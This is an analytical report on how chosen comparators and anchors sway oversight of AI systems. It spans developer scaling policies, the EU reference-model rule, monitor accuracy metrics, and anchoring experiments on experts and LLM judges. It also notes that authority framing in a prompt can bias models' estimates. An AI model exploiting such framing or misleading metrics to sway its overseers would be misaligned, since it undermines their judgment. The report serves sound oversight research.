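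Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful company will lose the ability to do useful safety research. It says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument goes beyond the earlier one about small contributions, because it suggests that a company could make the world less safe by keeping to a strict limit when others do not. Whether that is true depends on how much the company's continued presence improves other developers' behaviour, which is hard to measure and easy for the company to overestimate.

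The new policy describes its predecessor as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's models to acceptable levels, whether or not other developers did the same. But versions from October 2024 onward already contained the provision about lowering safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. The 2026 change, which made this possible exception part of the policy's basic structure, was therefore less abrupt than that description suggests.

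Some of the policy's capability thresholds still use a fixed baseline. One concerns AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. As an example of "otherwise", a footnote describes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 would not change that baseline. For existing weapons, the policy's table refers to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, without stating a comparison.

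The threshold for automated AI research also depends on a baseline. Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers found this ambiguous, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. The current version compares progress with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. If models normally improve by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase. Excluding AI's contribution from the baseline prevents faster progress from raising it and making the next acceleration look normal.

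Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall level of risk from its models. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the reports are meant to be candid about the whole picture, even when a model poses serious absolute risk but adds little marginal risk. That could make gradual increases in risk easier to notice. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. However, publishing the total risk doesn't limit it, and under the policy, Anthropic judges whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

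OpenAI made a smaller change in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, which contains the section on marginal risk, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### The European Union's reference-model rule

The European Union has written a comparison with earlier models into its Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the Code voluntary and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. When the Code was published in July 2025, the Commission said its AI Office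 could enforce the underlying rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing models a year later.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets companies do less for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Companies must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control.

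The company first needs a reference model that meets three conditions:

1. The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or has completed the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office.
2. The company knows enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For anyone else's, the assumption applies only if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it works).
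3. Nobody has other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not reasonably foresee the new model causing the harm in question in a materially different way. The new model's scores on all relevant light-weight benchmarks (standard tests) must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although the company may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to materially increase the risk. It has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

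If a new model passes for a given risk, the company no longer needs to have independent outsiders test it for that risk before release, or to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If it passes for every identified risk, the company can also stop sending the AI Office updated reports every six months. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model, and if all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety framework either.

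Companies can still choose a favourable reference model under this rule. Suppose a company has three qualifying past models that scored 20%, 30% and 40% on a test of hacking skill, and its new model scores 38%. The new model passes if the company chooses the 40% model as the reference. That choice does no harm if somebody has properly established that the 40% model's risk is acceptable, because the new model's risk is then acceptable too. A provision that lets a company match a competitor's model doesn't offer this assurance, because the competitor's model may be dangerous.

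The rule is weakest in its treatment of older models. A model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company that uses such a model may be relying on an absence of known problems instead of evidence of safety.

Several requirements limit a company's ability to choose a favourable reference model. It can rarely use a competitor's closed model, because it won't have the parameters. It must explain in its report to the AI Office how its own model and the reference model meet the criteria. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out all the duties it skipped.

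The Code is less clear about chains of comparisons. If a model that passed as similarly safe could serve as the next reference, small increases might accumulate as they do in the 10% calculation. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and elsewhere the Code treats similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of it. On this reading, a model that relied on the exemptions can't become a reference until the company completes the missing parts. A looser reading would allow a series of negligible increases to add up to more than a negligible one.

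A separate security provision exempts companies from the Code's rules for protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief could get something better for free, but the downloadable model doesn't have to be a safe reference model. Each time someone releases a more capable downloadable model, the exemption covers more models without any change to the Code. The provision also doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is worse overall but better at a dangerous task.

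The AI Act also uses a moving comparison to decide which models need this scrutiny. It defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a model could fall outside the definition because others have overtaken it. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations qualifies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warn that this fixed threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, although they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They want the Commission to focus on the most advanced models. That would save effort on models that have become ordinary, but it would also let the capability level that triggers the rules keep rising.

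### Comparators beside test results

Companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how it performed in safety tests. There is generally no rule that ties a decision to the comparison models and baselines in these cards, so any influence they have comes through readers' judgments.

A model card might report that a new model deceived users in 1.2% of test conversations, compared with 3% for its predecessor. Readers would see a 60% improvement. If the card instead compared the new model's rate with a competitor's 0.4% on the same test, the new model would look three times as deceptive as the competitor. The card could give a third impression by stating, also accurately, that the model would deceive users in 12,000 of every million conversations like those in the test.

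A developer that quotes only the 3% may not intend to mislead. Its own previous model is an obvious comparator, because customers want to know what has changed and the company can run the same test on both. Results for a competitor's model may not exist, or may come from a test with different settings. A researcher looking for strategic choice would need many cards and a list of the comparators each company could have used, much like the data Signori had for share offerings. Companies that switched comparators whenever the usual one became unflattering would be more suspicious than any single card.

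The EU's Code requires companies to give more context in their reports to the AI Office. They must explain how test scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and how scores vary between model versions and test settings. They must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection stops a company from presenting only its best examples, but the Code doesn't require a similar safeguard for the choice of comparators, and it doesn't require companies to report competitors' scores.

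Developers can also use an earlier model to decide when a new one needs closer examination. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant threshold. Because the promise refers to a named model, the comparison stays fixed as newer models appear.

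### Choosing what to measure

Developers must also agree on what to measure before they can compare models against a common limit. They could use perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better.

But predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable. A limit on perplexity might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. That training could make a model much better at hacking or research while barely changing its perplexity. Two models with accurately reported perplexities could then look equal under the limit although one was far more dangerous.

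## Experiments on people and AI models that review AI output

The choice of measure matters as much for the systems that watch AI models as for the models themselves. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A monitor, a system that checks each action and raises an alarm if it looks dangerous, catches 30 of the harmful ones and raises 30 false alarms. It has sorted 9,950 actions correctly, so its developer can truthfully call it 99.5% accurate, even though it missed 20 of the 50 harmful actions, or 40%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also be 99.5% accurate, because it would be right about the 9,950 harmless actions.

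An overseer deciding how much extra checking to add could hear any of these true figures:

| True figure | Extra checking it seems to call for |
|---|---|
| The monitor is 99.5% accurate | Occasional spot checks |
| A monitor that flags nothing is equally accurate | Full human review until better evidence arrives |
| It misses 40% of harmful actions | A second monitor, or far more human review |
| Half of its alarms are false | A person to confirm each alarm before anyone stops the agent |
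| Only 0.2% of the actions it passes are harmful | Very little, since a reviewer would read about 500 passed actions to find one harmful one |

The right amount of checking depends on how much damage a missed harmful action does. If a person can check an action reliably for $2, checking all 9,940 passed actions costs $19,880 and finds 20 harmful ones, or $994 per harmful action found. That is worth paying if a harmful action does more than about $1,000 of damage. The overseer can work this out from the 0.2% of passed actions that are harmful, but not from the 99.5% figure, because missed attacks and false alarms lower that figure equally.

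### Error rates and verdicts

Researchers at Brown University tested how two of these rates affect people's judgments. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on a radiology news site, describes the experiment. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

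| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| An AI system also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| An AI system also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| An AI system found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| An AI system found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, one extra figure reduced support for the patient by 16 points when the AI had missed the bleed and by 24 points when it had found it. In the cancer case, support changed by only 6 or 7 points, which could be due to chance with roughly 130 people in each group.

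A single AI system can have both error rates, and the monitor nearly does. The radiologist's lawyer could quote whichever rate suited the case, and the patient's lawyer would prefer that the jury hear neither.

The jurors may have been right to respond to the figures. If half of an AI system's alarms are false, a radiologist who disagrees with one is less likely to have been careless. If the system is rarely wrong when it flags nothing, a bleed that it missed was probably hard to see. The researchers suggest instead that reminding people that the AI is imperfect makes them more forgiving of the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect". The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because jurors gave only a verdict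 on whether the radiologist had met the standard of care. A figure could have changed their opinion of the radiologist's work or their idea of how good the work had to be.

### Stated accuracy and reliance

People who are told an AI system's past accuracy often accept too few of its answers. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) first answered difficult questions alone and got 37.0% right. After learning that the AI's past accuracy was about 76% and seeing its answers, they got 49.8% right. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, copying all its answers would have improved their score about three times as much. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their accuracy further.

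An earlier experiment, *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), varied an AI system's stated accuracy separately from its real accuracy. People who were correctly told that a system was 90% accurate still got only 65% of their own answers right. People agreed with the same system less often when the researchers falsely described it as 60% accurate, so the stated accuracy had an effect. But they agreed with it more often than with a system that really was 60% accurate, which suggests that they also judged its answers for themselves.

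This resembles the tendency to give good advice too little weight. A developer who tells such people a high and representative accuracy rate may correct an error rather than cause one.

Other experiments suggest that a model's stated accuracy affects how much people say they trust it more than how often they follow it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that trust depends on both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that both generally mattered more than a model's stated confidence in its predictions. Stated accuracy still had small effects. In Rechkemmer and Yin's data, it accounted for 3.5% of the variation in how much people said they trusted the model, but for less than 1% of the variation in how often they agreed with it or switched to its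 answer.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an AI system's stated accuracy. The analogies could improve people's understanding of the number, but didn't necessarily lead them to rely on the system more sensibly.

Direct experience with an AI also leaves people unsure of its error rate. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants warned about AI errors noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't warned. The two groups' average estimates of the error rate, 24.4% and 20.5%, did not differ reliably. Estimates varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of about 15 to 17 points. Someone that uncertain has good reason to give considerable weight to a quoted error rate, which also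 makes them easier for an interested party to influence.

### AI beside a human comparator

Developers often compare an AI system with the people who would otherwise do the work, but a favourable comparison doesn't always persuade people. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showing that people turned against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperformed humans overall.

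Reviewers' attitudes toward AI may matter more than any single figure. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate, while those who favoured automation accepted too many wrong suggestions. These attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People let more errors through when they had to supply the correction themselves.

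Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, describe a September 2023 report which found that taxis run by the self-driving company Cruise caused 94% fewer accidents than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence, although one accident hardly changed the statistics.

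Lehner and Yeo explain such decisions with a model in which the overseer is blamed heavily for errors that a human would not have made. In their example, a clinic considers using AI to read cancer scans. The AI reduces the share of cancers missed from 27.5% to 20%, and the value of the diagnoses rises from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. But a doctor using the AI sometimes misses a cancer that the same doctor would have found alone. Lehner and Yeo assume that a review will reveal 80% of these misses but only 1% of the cancers found because of the AI. Subtracting the expected blame lowers the clinic's value to 0.15, slightly less than without the AI.

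These numbers are illustrative, but a favorable comparator may not always sway a regulator. One who expects to be blamed for unusual accidents may set a strict threshold for them and ignore an average that compares well with humans.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate

Like the hospital reviewer, medical experts in one experiment had to make estimates with an outside number in view. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and most had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of cells that belonged to a tumour in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

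The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to predict the experts' final answers from their first estimates, which had a weight of 0.55, and the AI's estimates, which had a weight of 0.44. These weights imply that an expert who first estimated 20% would give a final answer roughly 9 points higher if the AI had estimated 40% than if it had also estimated 20%.

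Rosbach and colleagues also counted errors that changed a practical conclusion. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line could mislead doctors about whether to trust the test. In 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI from the correct side of the line to the wrong one. They call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In another 29 judgments, an expert followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one.

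The same experiment could therefore support two accurate but opposite summaries. A company selling the system could say that it reduced the experts' average error from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. A critic could reply that when the AI changed experts' minds about the 25% line, it misled them more often than it corrected them.

Rosbach and colleagues treat the weight of 0.44 as evidence of anchoring bias, but it is below the 0.5 that an equally accurate and independent adviser would deserve. More worryingly, experts also moved toward the AI when it was wrong, though by less.

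Part of the 0.44 may not come from the AI. People who judge an image twice rarely give the same answer both times, and a second look can bring them closer to the truth. Because the AI's estimates also tended to be near the truth, they would have partly predicted the second answers even if nobody had seen the estimates. Some of the 38 errors could also be ordinary inconsistency. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how much of each result the AI caused.

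The effect of time pressure is easier to isolate, because the experts saw the AI's estimates both with and without a countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), their average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The countdown did not increase the number of harmful changes of mind, but the answers after those changes were further from the truth, by an average of 28 points instead of 19. Röseler and colleagues found no detectable effect of time limits on general-knowledge questions, so the effect of time pressure may depend on the task.

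Experts who were more experienced or had been more confident in their first estimates relied on the AI less. Higher confidence during the second round was associated with more reliance, and the experts were more confident when they had the AI's help. An overseer who feels sure of a decision after reading an AI's assessment may therefore have been influenced by it more than one who feels unsure.

Wrong yes-or-no answers can have larger effects. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI. When an AI wrongly reported that an X-ray was clear, they missed 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the experiment presented the AI's results.

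### Earlier scores and AI judges

Companies also use AI models as reviewers. A language model can grade another model's answer and decide whether to publish it or send it back for revision. After a revision, the text the reviewing model receives may still include the earlier grade.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a record of an earlier score changes the next grade. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4.0 needed to pass. The texts included summaries, computer code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Sometimes the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring rules. At other times it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was and what score it had received before. The earlier score was always below 4.0, because a text that had passed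 would not need another review.

The researchers collected 185,271 valid judgments. Adding the record changed them as follows:

| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.74 |
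| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.19 |

The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. A small change in score can still change many acceptance decisions if many texts score close to the cutoff. Gemma-2-9B's average score fell by much less than DeepSeek-R1's, yet its acceptance rate fell slightly more. The effect was weakest for code reviews.

The earlier scores were random and contained no information about the texts, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A genuine score of 2.0 from a previous judge would give a model or a human reviewer some reason to doubt a text. The experiment shows that the models' judgments depended on the earlier scores, which matters to a company that counts those judgments as separate opinions. It doesn't show that the models gave the scores more weight than genuine scores would deserve.

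It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the number itself. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 without the record and about 4.36 with it, and an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the result about as much as one of 3.9. Under ordinary anchoring, 1.0 should lower it more, so the model may have reacted to the text having failed before. On one summarization task, however, the score it gave rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27. Since every earlier score was a failing one, the experiment can't show whether a high score would help a weak text pass.

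Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated the test on real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had already sorted 441 messages into three categories, and an older AI classifier had got about half of them right. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's mistakes when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's labels, but only 11.3% when it could see the wrong label. When the researchers attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1's accuracy on them fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

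On the summarization task, the record lowered GPT-4.1's average score by 0.43 points without a warning to disregard earlier scores and by 0.46 points with one. Asking the model to analyse the text step by step before scoring increased the drop to 0.63 points.

The warning also raised GPT-4.1's average score when there was no record, from 4.25 to 4.50. With the record, the average rose from 3.82 to 4.04. The model scored more generously, but the record still lowered its scores by about as much (0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it). Someone who tested only prompts that contained the record might wrongly conclude that the warning had worked, because it moved the average back above 4.0.

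The warning worked better on the messaging data. Wrong labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on the messages the classifier had got right, which was 74.4% with or without them, but they still made the model less likely to correct the classifier's mistakes. When the workflow allows it, removing the irrelevant record is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

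Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, varied the relevance of anchors for newer language models, as psychologists have done for people. Each model answered 50 factual questions after seeing the true answer either multiplied or divided by 1.5. The prompt attributed the same number sometimes to an unrelated random-number generator and sometimes to a reliable reference source.

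Jhang calculated an anchoring index from the logarithms of the numbers, so that 0 again means no effect and 1 means that the answers differed by the same ratio as the anchors:

| Model | Index for random numbers | Extra effect of a "reliable" source (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) |
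| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) |

On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol ignored the random numbers and moved their answers almost halfway toward the supposedly reliable ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash distinguished less between the two sources at its low-effort setting, and the experiment detected no distinction at its high-effort setting. The results for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B varied too much from question to question to support a conclusion. Jhang did not include these comparisons between sources among the study's formal hypothesis tests, so they need confirmation.

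A model that already knows the answer can easily ignore a random number, and several of these models knew many of the answers. A model that knew the answer could also reasonably ignore the "reliable" source, because its numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5's index of about 0.49 means that if the true answer was 100, sources giving 150 and 67 would lead it to answer roughly 122 and 82. The models that best distinguished the "reliable" source from a random number were therefore also the ones that a false claim of reliability misled most. Anyone who can add to a model's instructions may be able to exploit this by describing a figure as authoritative.

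Smaller models can respond even to irrelevant numbers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put a sentence about a slot machine that included a number before each of 100 multiple-choice questions, then compared the answers with those given when the sentence had no number. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a low number reduced the average answer by 14% of the range between the lowest and highest options, and a high number raised it by 20%. The shifts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 6% and 2%. Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that were confident of a wrong answer resisted anchors, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were right.

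### Selected comparators and the overseer's limit

No published experiment seems to have given overseers different accurate reference numbers for the same AI system and measured whether this changed how much risk they would accept. There is therefore only indirect evidence that developers could influence approval by choosing the reference number, such as the previous model's figure in a system card.

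The Brown University experiment is closest in subject, because adding a single error rate changed jurors' verdicts about whether someone's work had been good enough. But the researchers made up the rates and did not ask jurors what level of error they would accept. Eulenberg and Frey's experiment with fund benchmarks is closer in method and suggests that a point of comparison can change people's standards, but its participants were investing small sums, not deciding whether a system was safe.

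Kapetanovic and colleagues measured approvals directly, but they fixed the acceptance threshold at 4.0 and made up the earlier scores. In a direct test, several groups of reviewers would see the same trial results, each group with a different accurate reference number. The reviewers would then have to state both the error rate they expected and the highest one they would allow.

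## Tests of ways to reduce the pull

A reviewer can give a quoted number too much weight, or assume that a number picked for effect is typical. Correcting the weight reduces the error from a one-sided choice but doesn't remove it, as in the example of the rival with five fault rates. Researchers have mostly tested remedies for excess weight, often with numbers that nobody chose strategically.

### Warnings and payments for accuracy

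Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to help much. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes research by Wilson and colleagues, who told participants that a number might distort their answers and in which direction. Neither the warning nor a prize for the best estimate reduced the anchor's effect.

Some psychologists thought warnings might still work when people come up with the starting number themselves. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, a page that tracks replications, lists two later tests of research on such anchors. One found evidence against the idea. The other had mixed results overall but also found that warnings made no difference.

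A short lesson may not work either. In *Behavioral Public HR*, Cantarelli, Bellé and Belardinelli (2020) tested ways to correct several biases in public-sector staff. They eliminated the bandwagon effect (following other people's choices) and the effect of how a question is worded. But *Designing to Debias*, by Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, reports that Cantarelli and colleagues' educational method did not overcome anchoring.

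One reason may be that people can learn from a warning which way to correct their answer, but not how far. This is a bigger problem when the anchor is informative. A hospital reviewer who has moved from 3% to 5% after hearing about the older model's 8% should go back to 3.5%, not all the way to 3%, and she can't work out that figure from a general warning.

Large payments also don't remove the effect of arbitrary anchors. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 students in Nairobi, about half of whom did an anchoring task. These students used a digit of their phone number and their year of birth to generate an anchor of about 20 or 80. They then answered questions such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. A correct answer could earn some of them 130 shillings ($1.30) and others 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income.

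With the small bonus, the anchor had a weight of 0.49. The large bonus made students spend 24% longer on each question, but the weight rose by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from no change. The margin of error makes a reduction of more than about 0.14 unlikely. Enke and colleagues consider this evidence against the theory that people stop adjusting when further accuracy isn't worth the effort. The students may instead have had no useful knowledge, however hard they thought, unlike the participants in Meub and Proeger's simple forecasting tasks.

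Other remedies look more promising. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that debiasing reduced anchoring, although putting the anchor and the estimate on separate pages made little or no difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports smaller effects in studies that used debiasing. The term covers many methods, so the details of each one matter.

### Listing reasons why the number may be wrong

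Mussweiler and Strack thought that an anchor misleads people by bringing matching information to mind, so they tried making people think of information that didn't match. They tested this on 60 German car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years' experience.

An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to each expert's workplace and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He said he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. With half of the experts, he added that a friend had called the figure too high (or too low), and asked what argued against it. Every expert then estimated the car's value while standing beside it. The average estimates, in marks, were:

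| | Heard 2,800 | Heard 5,000 | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Gave reasons against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Giving reasons reduced the effect by two thirds. The experts were professionals who had the car in front of them, so the result is more relevant to overseers than most laboratory findings. But each group had only 15 experts, and the reduction only just reached statistical significance.

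Politeness could explain part of the result. A mechanic might hesitate to tell a customer that his car is worth far less than he thinks, and the friend's remark makes it easier to be frank. Mussweiler and Strack reply that politeness can't explain why giving reasons also raised estimates after the low figure. They add that experts who gave more reasons against the high figure tended to give lower estimates, although that link was weak. But the friend's opinion was also evidence about the car, so it could have changed estimates by itself. Some experts should have heard the opinion without being asked for reasons, to separate the two influences.

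Their second study suggests that listing reasons may not weaken the anchor. They asked 31 students to estimate political probabilities, such as Chancellor Kohl's chance of winning the next election, after seeing a supposedly random anchor of 20% or 80%. Some students listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. Students who argued for the event gave estimates about one standard deviation higher than those who argued against it. The gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors was 0.76 standard deviations without reasons, 0.77 after reasons for the event and 0.41 after reasons against it, but the variation among these gaps could easily be due to chance.

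In that study, listing reasons seems to have pushed estimates in the direction of the reasons, whatever the anchor was. This helps only if it counters a real bias by about the right amount. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that the technique can distort an accurate judgment. In the car study, it lowered the weight the experts gave the customer's figure from 0.47 to 0.16. If that figure had deserved a weight of 0.3, they would have gone from overusing it to underusing it.

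In the largest test on professionals, Nagtegaal and colleagues surveyed 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. One task was to set a maximum number of days for answering citizens' emails. The other was to rate an employee, which repeated an Italian experiment on the influence of earlier ratings. Requiring some participants to give two reasons why the anchor was inappropriate reduced anchoring, even though they did this online with no researcher present. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit seemed to depend on the context, and Nagtegaal and colleagues say the next step is to test the technique in real workplaces.

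Last year's rating is a true and relevant number, much like an older model's error rate. It is probably some evidence of how well the employee works, so reducing its influence doesn't necessarily make the new rating more accurate. A reviewer of an AI system could instead list how the older model differs from the new one. Those differences determine how much weight the older model's figure deserves, whereas reasons why the new model must be safer only lower the estimate. None of these experiments tested that version.

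### Recording an estimate before seeing the number

A reviewer could also write down an estimate before opening the developer's comparison. Experiments on advice use this order, and their participants usually give the other person's number too little weight, but those experiments also differ from anchoring experiments in other ways. The pathologists who judged tissue images recorded their own estimates first, and the AI system's estimates still influenced them. Neither result isolates the effect of the order, which would require randomly assigning reviewers to see the comparator before or after recording an estimate.

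Even if writing down an estimate before seeing the comparator doesn't reduce the pull, it lets an overseer measure the pull. A reviewer who writes down 3%, sees the older model's 8% and then settles on 5% has given the comparator a weight of 0.4. After many such reviews, the overseer could check whether reviewers consistently give comparators more weight than the evidence supports. Before seeing the comparator, the reviewer could also write down the highest acceptable error rate, because a comparator can move that too.

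The drawback is that people may cling to their first estimate. Suppose the reviewer's tests and the comparator are equally reliable, each with a standard deviation of 4 faults per 1,000 tasks. The best weight for the comparator is then 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 8. A reviewer who gives it a weight of only 0.2 has an average squared error of 10.9.

Never showing the comparator would be even worse, with an error of 16, twice the lowest possible. Hiding a number makes sense when it isn't informative, like the random earlier scores that AI reviewers kept following after a warning. When the number is useful, showing it later reduces accuracy less than never showing it.

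### A number from the opposing side

In a damages trial, the defence can answer a high demand by proposing a low sum. Defence lawyers often avoid this because they fear that jurors will take any sum as an admission of liability. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016) tested the tactic on mock jurors with a shortened medical malpractice trial. The plaintiff's lawyer made one of two demands, and the defence ignored it, attacked it or proposed a much lower sum.

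CLM, a magazine for the insurance claims industry, reports that proposing a lower sum worked best for the defence. Juries that heard a lower sum were more likely to find for the defence than juries that heard either of the other replies. Campbell and colleagues conclude that proposing a lower sum did not hurt the defence on liability.

Other experiments give less consistent results. In the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, the average effect compared with no anchor was 0.63 standard deviations for anchors presented alone and 0.40 for those paired with an opposing number. But when experiments compared a high anchor with a low one, the effect was larger with an opposing number (1.18 versus 0.84), though that difference could be due to chance.

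The second kind of experiment may be unable to show the benefit. Suppose a high demand adds $100,000 to the award jurors would otherwise give, a low demand adds $40,000, and the defence's figure subtracts $50,000 in both cases. The defence's figure brings both awards closer to the jurors' own view, but the gap between them is $60,000 with or without it. If the defence's figure also makes awards vary less from juror to juror, the same gap will look larger in standard deviations.

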